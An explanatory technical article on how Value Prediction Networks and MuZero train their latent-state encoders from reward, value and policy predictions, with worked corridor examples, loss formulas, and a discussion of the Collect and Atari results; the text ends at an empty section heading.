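# How Value Prediction Networks and MuZero learn their state representations

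## What is a state encoder, and what can train it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. Agents that work from images usually pass each image through a neural network called the encoder, which turns it into a much smaller vector or grid of numbers called the latent state. The agent's other networks take the latent state as input instead of the image.

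Some agents also plan by predicting where a series of actions would lead before committing to the first one. Oh, Singh and Lee's *Value Prediction Network* (2017) and MuZero, the DeepMind system that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), both plan inside the latent state. Both are trained to predict reward and long-run reward, and MuZero is also trained to predict the moves that a search recommends. Neither is trained to reproduce images from its latent state, although training on future images is another natural way to build a predictor for planning.

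### A corridor with two coins

Take a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts on square 2 and can step left or right. Square 1 holds a small coin worth 2 points, and square 5 holds a large one worth 10. Picking up either coin ends the game, and all other steps earn nothing.

This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the usual formal setting for reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything relevant to what comes next: on square 3, it makes no difference how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. The return is the sum of the rewards from some time step onward, shrunk by γ for each step of delay:

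$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks right from square 2 collects 0, 0 and 10, so its return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. If the agent always walks right, squares 2, 3 and 4 have values 8.1, 9 and 10. If it always walks left, their values are 2, 1.8 and 1.62. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Under the best policy, Q for square 2 is 2 for left and 8.1 for right. An agent with correct Q-values for the best policy doesn't need to plan, because it can choose the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

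Q-learning estimates those numbers from experience. It rests on an identity, the Bellman equation, by which the best action value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Suppose the agent steps right from square 2, earns 0, and currently estimates that the best action on square 3 is worth 6. Its training target for "right on square 2" is then 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The 6 is itself an estimate, and using it in place of rewards not yet observed is called bootstrapping. When the estimate for square 3 later rises to 9, the target rises to 8.1. The large coin's effect on the estimates spreads back along the corridor this way, one square at a time, unless the agent adds up several real rewards before using an estimate.

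### Why images need an encoder

A table with six entries, one for each combination of three squares and two actions, would be enough to learn the corridor. But if the agent saw a picture of the corridor instead of the square's number, and a torch flickered on the wall, each flicker would make a new picture. The table would treat each picture as a new state.

An Atari 2600 game, the standard test for these agents, produces frames of 210 × 160 pixels. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues converted the frames to greyscale, reduced them to 84 × 84 pixels and stacked the last four, which still leaves 28,224 numbers. They stacked frames because a single frame does not fully determine the state of the game. For example, a still image of a ball does not show which way it is moving. An encoder therefore often takes a history of observations as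 input, and its output has to stand in for a state that the agent never receives.

According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025), a latent state with too little information rules out the best policy, while one with too much slows learning. In the corridor, a good encoder would map all pictures of square 3 to nearby latent states whatever the torch is doing, so that what the agent learns from one picture applies to the rest.

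The encoder learns these rules through backpropagation. Its weights start out random, and the training program computes an error at some output, works out how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An error can therefore change the encoder only if an unbroken chain of differentiable steps connects the two. Designers sometimes break the chain on purpose with an operation called stop-gradient, which passes numbers forward unchanged but stops the error from propagating back. In *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), for example, some agents have a network that produces images from the latent state for people to look at, and a stop-gradient prevents errors in those images from changing the encoder.

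### Which errors reach the encoder

The plainest arrangement trains the encoder on value error and nothing else. Mnih and colleagues' agent, the deep Q-network or DQN, works this way. Two convolutional layers and a layer of 256 units process the stacked frames, and a last linear layer outputs one Q-value for each action, between 4 and 18 of them depending on the game. Everything up to the 256 units can count as the encoder, though the paper itself draws no such line. For each remembered step of play the loss is

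$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta_{\text{old}}) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

where θ stands for the current weights and θ_old for an earlier copy that training holds fixed. The correction starts at Q(s, a) and runs back through every layer. One step of play thus corrects one number, the Q-value of the action that the agent took, and the encoder has to learn all it ever learns from a long stream of such corrections. DQN is a model-free agent, meaning that it has no learned model with which to predict the next state. Other model-free agents train a policy directly, and there the policy's error takes the same path into the encoder.

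This signal was enough for DQN to beat all earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. But it provides little information when rewards are rare. In the corridor, until the agent finds its first coin, each target is a reward of zero plus a discounted estimate of future reward.

Images provide a much denser training signal. A second network, the decoder, learns to reconstruct the current observation from the latent state, or to predict a future one, and the pixel-by-pixel error propagates back through the decoder into the encoder. With DQN's input, that would mean 28,224 targets per step instead of one, none of which depends on reward. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained its components in separate stages. A large model first learned from recorded play without any task, so the game score did not influence the encoder. A small controller then learned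 to act using that model.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version of Dreamer, which trains all its parts at the same time. Errors in the reconstructed image, the predicted reward and the predicted end of the episode all change the encoder, and a further loss pushes latent states to be easy to predict. Dreamer also improves its policy on imagined trajectories, but the losses from that training don't change the encoder, as *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) explains. Hafner and colleagues tested which signals mattered on 14 tasks by blocking either the image gradients or the reward and value gradients from shaping the latent state, and found that performance depended mostly on the image gradients.

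Training an encoder to reconstruct images has a drawback: pixel error ignores whether a pixel matters to the task. A flickering torch that covers a tenth of the screen contributes far more error than a coin four pixels wide. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses this problem as "objective mismatch", where a model too small to capture everything may use its capacity on the background because that lowers the error fastest.

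An encoder can also be trained by prediction within the latent space. A dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. The target is the encoder's own output for the observation that actually came next, so the comparison involves no pixels. But the encoder now produces both the prediction's input and its target. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) points out that an encoder can trivially make the prediction perfect by mapping every input to the same constant. Researchers call this collapse, and it leaves the latent state worthless.

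The usual precaution against collapse is a stop-gradient on the target, which is often computed by a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The prediction error then changes the encoder only through the encoding that the prediction starts from. *Reinforcement Learning* reports proofs that this precaution prevents collapse for linear encoders, but convergence for general networks remains an open problem. Most designs also add a loss that a constant encoding could not satisfy, such as reward prediction. TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control such as robot movement, combines latent prediction with reward and value losses, and *stable-worldmodel* (2026) describes all of TD-MPC2's parts as learning jointly.

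Value Prediction Networks and MuZero rely on the remaining signal, which also uses a dynamics function but never compares one latent state with another. For example, we can encode the picture of square 2 and then unroll the dynamics function, which means applying it repeatedly, for three steps with the action "right". After each step, small networks predict a reward and a value from the latent state. The rewards should be 0, 0 and 10, and the values under the best policy should be 9, 10 and then 0 because the game is over. If the third predicted reward is 4, the correction passes back through all three applications of the dynamics function and into the encoder.

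So an event three steps away can correct the encoder without bootstrapping, and the correction applies to one particular sequence of actions. If another stored game begins with a step left, the same latent state has to yield a reward of 2. DQN's latent state for square 2 has to support two numbers, 2 and 8.1, while the unrolled model's latent state has to support a correct forecast for every action sequence in the training data. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, call this implicit learning of the dynamics, because the dynamics function improves only through errors in the costs (in effect, negative rewards) predicted from its output.

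Few agents train their encoder with only one signal. The table lists the errors that change the encoder's weights in several agents, including EfficientZero, a successor of MuZero that adds a latent-prediction loss.

| Agent | Value | Reward | Policy | Next latent state | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | yes | – | – | – | – |
| *World Models* | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Dreamer, third version | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
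| TD-MPC2 | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| Value Prediction Network | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| MuZero | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| EfficientZero | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |

### Planning and tree search

Planning means using a model to work out the consequences of actions before taking them. Anyone with the rules of the corridor can try "right, right, right" on paper and find the 10 points. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, was given the rules of chess, Go and shogi. An agent without rules must learn a model. It can use the model in the background to generate practice material for its policy, as Dreamer does, or at the moment of decision to compare possible futures for each move. Either way, errors tend to compound because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. Predicting whole images at every imagined step also takes a lot of computation, and Schrittwieser and colleagues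 consider planning at that level intractable for large problems. Oh and colleagues started from the premise that planning requires only the rewards and values of future states.

Tree search organises the comparison. The current state is the root, each action leads to a branch, and the branches multiply quickly: with 18 actions, five steps ahead already gives about 1.9 million sequences. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores a small, well-chosen part of this tree. It walks down from the root, at each state s taking the action with the highest score

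$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here Q is the average result of that action so far, N counts visits, c is a constant, and P is a prior probability from a policy network. The second term favours actions with a high prior and few visits. When the search reaches a state outside the tree, it adds the state, uses the value network's estimate instead of playing on to the end, and updates the averages along the path. For example, if an action has an average of 6 after three visits, a new result of 10 raises it to 7. After many passes, the share of visits each action received at the root serves as an improved policy, and AlphaZero and MuZero train their policy networks to match it.

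### Few targets, and no required meaning

At every node this search uses a reward, a value and a set of prior probabilities. It doesn't use pixels, so it is reasonable to train the model on those three quantities alone. It is puzzling that this is enough, because in an Atari game with 18 actions, each time step gives MuZero at most 20 target numbers: one reward, one value and 18 probabilities. From these the encoder has to learn what to extract from an image, and the resulting state has to remain usable after the dynamics function has transformed it several times, sometimes along action sequences that the agent never tried. Yet MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in all three board games without being given the rules.

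The training also doesn't make the latent state look like the state of the game. An encoder could represent squares 2, 3 and 4 as the numbers 2, 3 and 4, as the number of steps remaining to the large coin, or as 7, −1 and 40. The errors are the same as long as the dynamics function and the prediction networks fit the code. The encoder may drop the torch, since no target depends on it, but no term in the loss penalises keeping it. Even two latent states for the same moment can differ. The agent can encode the picture of square 3 directly, or encode square 2 and unroll one step right, and training pushes both results towards the same predictions without requiring the same numbers. Oh and colleagues say in their definition that the latent state is "not an environment state or even an approximation to one".

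## How does a Value Prediction Network learn its encoder?

*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea of training a model only on what a planner needs slightly before the Value Prediction Network (VPN). It built a planning algorithm called value iteration into a neural network. Value iteration repeatedly sets the value of every state to the value of its best action. On a map where each square leads only to its neighbours, a convolutional layer with one output channel per action, followed by a maximum across the channels, can do this for all squares at once. Earlier layers turn the picture of the map into a grid of rewards, and errors in the final choice of action pass back through every repetition to correct those layers. After training on demonstrations of shortest routes, the network reached the goal on 97% of unseen 28 × 28 maps, against 74.2% for an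 ordinary convolutional network. But the value iteration network computes a value for every state before each decision, so, as Oh and colleagues point out, it needs a small state space with local connections, such as a grid.

*The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) doesn't use the map. Its network encodes the input as a latent state, unrolls a model for up to 16 internal steps, and adds up the rewards and values it predicts along the way. Training compares this total with the real return. An internal step doesn't have to correspond to a time step. In a maze, for example, the network often predicted several moves of a path in one step. The Predictron doesn't take actions as inputs, so it can predict how a given process will turn out but can't plan a sequence of moves. Oh and colleagues call the VPN a "grounded" Predictron because each step of its model corresponds to one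 real decision and takes that decision as an input. Three months after the VPN, *TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) introduced TreeQN, which builds a complete tree of possible actions inside the network so that training errors pass back through every branch.

### Four modules and one loss

The VPN has four modules. The encoder produces the latent state s, and the transition module, which is the VPN's dynamics function, turns s and a choice o into the next latent state s′. The outcome module takes the same two inputs and predicts a reward r and a discount γ. The value module predicts the value of a latent state. Together they give

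$$Q(s,o) = r + \gamma V(s')$$

where DQN would output the Q-value directly.

The choice o is an option, a course of action that can last several time steps, such as walking to the next junction. This is why the network predicts a discount. In the corridor with two coins, the option "walk right to the end" takes three steps from square 2. Its reward is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and its discount is 0.9³ = 0.729. The planner multiplies the value of whatever comes afterwards by this discount.

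Training uses fragments of play up to ten decisions long. For decision t, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t=\sum_{l=1}^{k}\left[(\hat v_{t,l}-R_t)^2+(\hat r_{t,l}-r_t)^2+(\hat n_{t,l}-n_t)^2\right]$$

Here R_t is the target for the value, r_t is the reward the agent received, and n_t is the number of time steps the option took. Hats mark the network's predictions, and l is the number of options each prediction has to take into account, up to a limit k. The network predicts a discount, which the loss converts to a number of steps with a logarithm. With a discount of 0.9 per step, if the network predicts 0.81 for an option whose discount is 0.729, the error is one step (two instead of three), although the discounts differ by only 0.081.

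Suppose the agent walks right three times from square 2, one square per decision, and k is 3. The rewards are 0, 0 and 10. The network predicts the 10 three times: from the picture of square 4 with no transition, from the picture of square 3 after one transition, and from the picture of square 2 after two. All three errors change the same encoder weights. In the longest prediction, let s₀ be the encoding of square 2, and s₁ and s₂ the latent states that the transition module produces from it. By the chain rule,

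$$\frac{\partial (10-\hat r)^2}{\partial \theta_{\text{enc}}} = -2\,(10-\hat r)\;\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial s_2}\;\frac{\partial s_2}{\partial s_1}\;\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial s_0}\;\frac{\partial s_0}{\partial \theta_{\text{enc}}}$$

The two middle factors describe how each latent state depends on the one before it. If the transition module's output does not depend on some feature of its input, the corresponding entries are zero, and this prediction does not train the encoder to represent that feature. The encoder and the transition module therefore have to improve together.

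A residual connection in the transition module makes this easier. The module computes only a change and adds it to the old latent state: s′ = s + g(s, o). The derivative of s′ with respect to s is then the identity matrix plus the derivative of g, so corrections reach the encoder even early in training, when g has learned little. The connection also favours latent states that change little from one step to the next. A conference reviewer of Oh and colleagues' paper asked how much of the representation's quality came from this connection rather than from the loss. The paper has no run without the connection. The reviewer also noted that nothing in the loss forces the latent state to be useful for planning. In the extreme case, the encoder could give every observation its own arbitrary code, as in a lookup table, and nothing learned about one observation would carry over to another.

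The sum in the loss starts at l = 1, so every value prediction comes after at least one transition. The loss therefore never trains the value module on a latent state that comes directly from the encoder. Planning doesn't use the value of such a state either, because the formula for Q needs only V(s′). So the encoder has to give the transition and outcome modules a good starting point, but the current value need not be readable directly from its latent state.

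During training, the VPN makes all these predictions along the one sequence of options that the agent chose. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) uses this to distinguish two groups of methods. Value Iteration Networks and TreeQN put the whole search for a better policy inside the trained network, while the Predictron, the VPN and MuZero train only the prediction of values and leave any search to a separate procedure. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests that the two designs may learn different things. A Value Iteration Network needs to learn only the aspects of the environment that determine the best action or its value, whereas a VPN also has to predict the results of bad sequences in the data, such as walking to the small coin in the corridor.

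What the encoder learns then depends on which sequences the agent tries. Oh and colleagues reduced this dependence in one of their two test domains. Before training, they collected a million transitions from a random policy, which they used as extra data for the reward and discount predictions. They report that this slightly improved performance.

### The planning rule

A VPN can plan to any depth d. With depth 1, it uses Q = r + γV(s′) as it stands. With greater depth, it replaces V(s′) by a mixture of the value module's direct estimate and the result of looking further ahead:

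$$Q^d(s,o)=r+\gamma V^d(s'),\qquad V^d(s')=\frac{1}{d}V(s')+\frac{d-1}{d}\max_{o'} Q^{d-1}(s',o')$$

For example, take an option with a predicted reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9. The value module estimates V(s′) = 4, but the best option available from s′ has a Q-value of 6. One-step planning uses only the value module's estimate and gives 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Two-step planning averages the two estimates, so V²(s′) = 5 and the result is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If it used only the look-ahead estimate, the result would be 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4.

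At depth 3, the weights are one third and two thirds, and the look-ahead is itself a mixture. These weights make the final number a plain average of d estimates. Each estimate uses predicted rewards up to a different point along the best path, then the value module from there. Oh and colleagues propose this weighting without deriving it from a principle, but averaging limits the effect of any single bad estimate. To save computation, the planner follows the four most promising options at each of the first three steps and only the best one after that. Five-step planning with four options then covers 64 sequences instead of 1,024.

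During training, the planner chooses the agent's options, except for a fraction chosen at random for exploration, and supplies the value used to bootstrap each training target. Within a fragment, the target R_t is the reward plus the discounted target for the next decision. At the end of the fragment, where no observed rewards remain, the target is the highest Q-value that d-step planning finds. As in DQN, a target network with an older copy of the weights computes this Q-value. Training refreshes the copy every 10,000 steps.

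If the option in the example were the best one at the end of a fragment, two-step planning would give a value of 5.5 there instead of 4.6, and the discounted difference would change the value targets for every earlier decision in the fragment. The planner thus influences the encoder even though no error passes back through the search. This can speed up learning, since better predictions lead to better targets, which lead to better predictions. It can also harm learning, because the planner takes a maximum over options that the agent may never have tried in that position, and an overestimate by the transition or outcome module has a good chance of ending up in the targets.

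### Collecting goals in a maze

Oh and colleagues built a small game, Collect, in which short-sighted play does fairly well but is not optimal. Each episode has a new 10 × 10 map with walls, an agent and eight goals in random places. The agent has 20 time steps. It gains 2 points for reaching a goal and loses 0.2 for each step. The four options are to move left, right, up or down as far as the next junction or the end of the corridor. In a stochastic version, each goal moves by one square with probability 0.3 at every step, and an option repeats with the same probability.

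The comparison includes four learned agents. VPN(5) predicts and plans five options ahead, and VPN(1) only one. The DQN baseline stacks the VPN's encoder, transition and value modules into one network that outputs Q-values, with a larger value module to keep the number of parameters equal. OPN(5), the observation-prediction network, also plans five options ahead, but its model predicts the next picture of the map, and a separate network estimates values from pictures. Two hand-written programs are included for reference. The greedy one always goes to the nearest goal, and the shortest-path one searches exhaustively for the best route, assuming that nothing moves at random. After training, the agents also played on two kinds of map they had not seen before, one with five goals instead of eight and one with more walls. The table gives the average reward per episode.

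| Version of the game | Greedy | Shortest path | DQN | VPN(1) | OPN(5) | VPN(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 8.61 | 9.71 | 8.66 | 8.94 | 9.30 | 9.29 |
| Deterministic, fewer goals | 5.13 | 5.82 | 4.57 | 4.92 | 5.45 | 5.43 |
| Deterministic, more walls | 7.79 | 8.98 | 7.08 | 7.64 | 8.36 | 8.31 |
| Stochastic | 7.58 | 7.64 | 7.85 | 7.84 | 7.55 | 8.11 |
| Stochastic, fewer goals | 4.48 | 4.36 | 4.11 | 4.27 | 4.09 | 4.45 |
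| Stochastic, more walls | 7.04 | 7.22 | 6.72 | 7.15 | 6.79 | 7.46 |

In the deterministic game, perfect play scores only 1.10 points more than greedy play. DQN closes about 5% of that gap, VPN(1) 30% and VPN(5) 62%. Oh and colleagues suspect that DQN's six convolutional layers can't carry out the combinatorial search needed to find a good route, while the VPN does part of that search explicitly.

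On unfamiliar maps the difference is larger. DQN scores well below the greedy program in all four rows, while VPN(5) beats the greedy program in three and roughly ties with it in the fourth, the stochastic game with fewer goals (4.45 against 4.48). This suggests that what DQN learned depended partly on the typical layout of its training maps. The VPN's encoder and transition module still produced usable forecasts on the new maps. But the VPN also plans afresh on each map, so we can't tell from this result whether its encoder alone generalises better than DQN's.

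OPN(5) matches VPN(5) in every deterministic row. The pictures in Collect are simple, and without randomness the OPN learned to predict them almost perfectly, so the VPN gained little from not predicting them except, usually, faster learning. In the stochastic game, OPN(5) drops to 7.55, slightly below the greedy program, while VPN(5) has the best score.

### The value of an average picture

The explanation is that OPN(5) is deterministic, so it must predict a single picture for a given observation and option, even when the outcome is random. Suppose a goal moves to cell A or cell B with equal probability, and let p be the predicted brightness of cell A. The expected squared error for cell A is ½(1 − p)² + ½p², which is lowest at p = ½. The best prediction therefore shows a goal at half brightness in each cell, which never occurs in the game. Oh and colleagues observed such blurry averages.

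Suppose the position is worth 8 with the goal in A and 2 with the goal in B, so its expected value is 5. The value network was trained only on pictures with whole goals. If a and b are the brightness of the two cells, the formula 8a + 2b gives the right answer for both real pictures and 5 for the average one. But 8a² + 2b² is also right for both real pictures, and it gives 2.5 for the average one. Training on real pictures can't distinguish the two formulas. In general, V(E[x]), the value of the average observation, differs from E[V(x)], the average of the values, and the planner needs the second.

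*Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the value is a linear function of the features the model predicts, planning with the average next state gives exactly the same result as planning with the full distribution. Otherwise, the results will probably differ. OPN(5) estimates values with a multi-layer convolutional network, which is far from linear in the pixels.

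The VPN is deterministic too, but its predicted latent state doesn't have to match a picture or an average of anything. The value target is sometimes 8 and sometimes 2, so the squared error pushes the predicted value towards 5, and the transition module can output any latent state to which the value module assigns 5. Oh and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis, and Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) proved a version of it in *λ-models*. Their proof assumes that the environment's states form a connected and compact space, that transition probabilities change continuously from state to state, and that the encoder and the value function are continuous, with no two states sharing a latent state. Under these conditions, some deterministic function on latent states gives the correct expected value after one step. Connectedness matters because a continuous function that takes the values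 2 and 8 on a connected space must also take the value 5 somewhere.

The proof shows that such a function exists, but not that training will find it, and it covers only one step and one value function. It also doesn't show that deterministic models are the best choice. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) compared deterministic models with models that predict a distribution over latent states on simulated robot control tasks. The probabilistic models did better on the dog tasks, even though the simulator has no randomness, while a deterministic model did best on the humanoid tasks.

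The VPN and OPN(5) also differ in more than their prediction targets. OPN(5) uses separate networks for its model and its value function, whereas the VPN trains one encoder for both. The stochastic result therefore favours one whole design over another, and it can't show how adding an observation loss would affect the VPN's encoder. One hint that it might hurt comes from Farquhar and colleagues, who got poor results when they trained TreeQN jointly with a decoder in informal experiments. They attribute the same finding to Oh and colleagues.

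### Planning deeper than in training

The loss does not constrain latent states after more than k transitions, so a VPN may not be able to plan further ahead than it did in training. Oh and colleagues tested this in the deterministic game by training several VPNs, each with a fixed depth, and then varying the planning depth from 1 to 10 during evaluation. VPNs with a training depth above 2 scored higher when they planned deeper than they had in training. Another VPN, trained to predict ten options ahead while planning only five ahead, did best with a planning depth of 10. So the unrolled latent states stay usable for at least a few steps beyond the k transitions that the loss covers.

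However, the greater the prediction depth in training, the worse the VPN did when it planned only one step ahead. *Value Prediction Network* describes this as a trade of short-term for long-term planning. This matters for the encoder because it shows that training with more prediction steps doesn't automatically improve decisions made with one step of look-ahead.

### Atari, and three explanations for the gain

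The Atari tests used nine games. Each option repeated one joystick action for ten frames, and the VPN predicted three options ahead, or about half a second of play. It scored higher than the DQN baseline on seven games and lower on Alien and Ms. Pacman. The predictions that were inspected made sense. For example, in one position in Seaquest, a submarine game, the VPN gave the highest value to a sequence in which the submarine destroys an enemy and the lowest to one in which the enemy destroys the submarine.

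Farquhar and colleagues later ran TreeQN on the same nine games, along with a DQN baseline of their own.

| Game | DQN baseline for the VPN | VPN | DQN baseline for TreeQN | TreeQN, depth 1 | TreeQN, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,804 | 1,429 | 1,969 | 2,321 | 2,497 |
| Amidar | 535 | 641 | 1,033 | 1,030 | 1,170 |
| Crazy Climber | 41,658 | 54,119 | 71,623 | 107,983 | 104,932 |
| Enduro | 326 | 382 | 625 | 800 | 825 |
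| Frostbite | 3,058 | 3,811 | 3,968 | 2,254 | 581 |
| Krull | 12,438 | 15,930 | 7,860 | 10,836 | 11,035 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,804 | 2,689 | 2,774 | 3,030 | 3,277 |
| Q*bert | 12,592 | 14,517 | 14,468 | 15,688 | 15,970 |
| Seaquest | 2,951 | 5,628 | 3,465 | 9,302 | 8,241 |

The newer DQN baseline beats the VPN on six of the nine games, even though Farquhar and colleagues scored it more strictly. They averaged over exactly five agents, while the VPN paper averaged over the best five of an unspecified number. This doesn't invalidate the original comparison, in which the two agents shared most of their architecture and training procedure. But it means that ordinary differences in implementation can matter as much as the switch from DQN to VPN, so the VPN's seven wins out of nine in that comparison are weak evidence for a better encoder.

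Oh and colleagues give three possible reasons for the gain. Planning three options ahead may lead to better moves. Predicting several future rewards and values may train a better encoder, which would help even an agent that never planned. Or the targets computed by planning may be more accurate than DQN's, so the agent learns more from the same amount of play. Only the second reason concerns which kind of loss trains a good encoder. The Atari experiments can't separate the three, because the VPN had all of these advantages over DQN at once and there was no Atari run with VPN(1).

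The Collect experiments also vary the planning depth after training, which leaves the encoder and all other weights unchanged. The improvement from deeper planning in these tests must therefore come from better decisions during play. The experiments don't separate the other two explanations, because going from VPN(1) to VPN(5) simultaneously increases the number of predictions in the loss, the planning depth used to compute the targets and the depth used to act.

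VPNs trained on multi-step prediction play poorly when they plan only one step ahead. This could mean that the training did not improve the encoder's latent states, but the value module could equally be at fault. Five-step planning gives the module's direct estimate of the next state's value a weight of only one fifth, so errors in it do little harm, whereas one-step planning depends on it completely. Fitting a new value module to the frozen latent states would show which module is responsible, but the paper does not include this test.

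TreeQN offers some indirect evidence that reward and value predictions shape a useful latent state without much look-ahead. Increasing its depth from 1 to 2 changed most Atari scores only slightly, and depth 1 already beat the matching DQN baseline on seven games. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that splitting the Q-value into a reward and the value of the next state is useful in itself. In a tuning experiment on Seaquest, they found that a loss on predicted rewards improved the score, while a loss that pulled unrolled latent states towards encoded ones did not. These findings may not carry over to the VPN, however, because TreeQN trains through its whole tree.

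To isolate the effect of the extra predictions on the network, a direct test would train a VPN with three-step predictions but use one-step planning for both the targets and the choice of moves. Adding deeper planning only to the targets, and then only to the choice of moves, would measure the other two effects. Oh and colleagues ran none of these variants on Atari.

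## How does MuZero train its encoder?

MuZero appeared two years after the Value Prediction Network (VPN) and trains its encoder in much the same way. It unrolls a dynamics function along a stored sequence of actions and backpropagates errors in the predicted rewards and values into the encoder. Schrittwieser and colleagues call the VPN perhaps the closest precursor to MuZero, but note that it predicts no policy. MuZero predicts a policy from every latent state, uses it to guide a tree search, and trains it to match the moves the search favored. Its encoder therefore has to supply the information needed to choose moves as well as to predict rewards and values.

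### The three networks

MuZero consists of an encoder h, a dynamics function g and a prediction function f:

$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad r^k,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad p^k,v^k=f(s^k)$$

The encoder outputs the latent state s⁰, and the superscript k counts unrolled steps. The dynamics function g returns a predicted reward r and the next latent state. Like the VPN's transition module, g is deterministic, a restriction that Stochastic MuZero later removed. The prediction function computes the policy prior p and the value v from any latent state, encoded or unrolled.

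The dynamics function never receives another observation, so s⁰ has to contain everything that will matter later in the forecast, and a long history helps. In Atari games, the encoder receives the last 32 colour frames, where DQN received four, and the last 32 actions, because an action doesn't always have a visible effect. In Go and shogi the input covers the last eight positions, but in chess it covers 100 so that the network can predict draws correctly. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and a single position doesn't show how many such moves have been played.

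In Atari, the encoder's input is 128 planes of 96 × 96 numbers, or nearly 1.2 million numbers. The encoder halves the resolution four times and outputs a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, 9,216 in total, so it has to compress its input. In Go, the latent state is a 19 × 19 grid with 256 numbers for each point, 92,416 in total. That is ample room for the whole position, since each of the 361 points is either empty, black or white. If a Go encoder loses part of the position, the cause must therefore be its training rather than its architecture.

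### One search, step by step

Before each move, MuZero encodes the current history once and builds a search tree from that single latent state. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. In each simulation, MuZero chooses actions by the MCTS formula, with a rescaled Q and a slowly growing factor c(s) in place of the constant:

$$\bar Q(s,a)+c(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},\qquad c(s)=1.25+\ln\frac{N(s)+19{,}653}{19{,}652}$$

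After 800 visits, the logarithm adds only 0.04. Suppose "left" has a prior of 0.7, three visits and an average result of 0.2, while "right" has a prior of 0.3, one visit and an average result of 0.6. Left scores 0.2 + 0.7 × 2/4 × 1.25 = 0.64 and right scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 2/2 × 1.25 = 0.98, so the simulation goes right even though left has the higher prior.

The bar over Q means that the value has been rescaled. Board game values have known limits, but Atari scores can be any size, and a prior between 0 and 1 would have almost no influence next to a value of 5,000. MuZero therefore subtracts the lowest value found in the tree so far from Q and divides the result by the difference between the highest and lowest values.

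When a simulation reaches an action that isn't in the tree yet, MuZero applies the dynamics function and the prediction function once each, then stores the new latent state with its reward, value and prior. A search with 50 simulations thus uses one latent state from the encoder and 50 from the dynamics function. The encoder affects the search mostly through the 50 states derived from its output.

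The last stage, backup, updates the average result of each action on the path. An action's result is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards from that action on, plus the discounted value of the new latent state. In the corridor, a simulation that starts on square 3 and steps right twice should predict rewards of 0 and 10 and then a value of 0. With γ = 0.9, the second step's result is 10 and the first step's is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

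### Targets from the search

Suppose the search ends with 10 of 50 root visits for "left" and 40 for "right". The policy target is then 20% and 80%, while the prior in the example was 70% and 30%. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two. Its gradient with respect to the network's raw score for each action is the predicted probability minus the target, which is +0.5 for "left" and −0.5 for "right". This gradient then passes back through the prediction function into the latent state.

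MuZero also uses the visit counts to sample the moves it plays. In Atari, it raises the counts to the power 1/T before normalising them. The temperature T is 1 for the first half of training, then 0.5, then 0.25. At T = 0.5, counts of 10 and 40 give probabilities of 6% and 94%. As T falls, the encoder's training data contain fewer of the moves that the search rarely visited.

The value target in Atari combines ten observed rewards with a value from a later search:

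$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^{n}\nu_{t+n}$$

Here u is an observed reward, ν is the average value the search found at the root, and n = 10. For example, if n = 2 and an agent walks right from square 2 of the corridor, it collects no reward in two steps. The search on square 4 estimates a value of 9.5, so the target for square 2 is 0.81 × 9.5 = 7.7, while the true value is 8.1. In board games MuZero doesn't bootstrap, and the target for every position is the final result (−1, 0 or +1).

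### What the policy target adds

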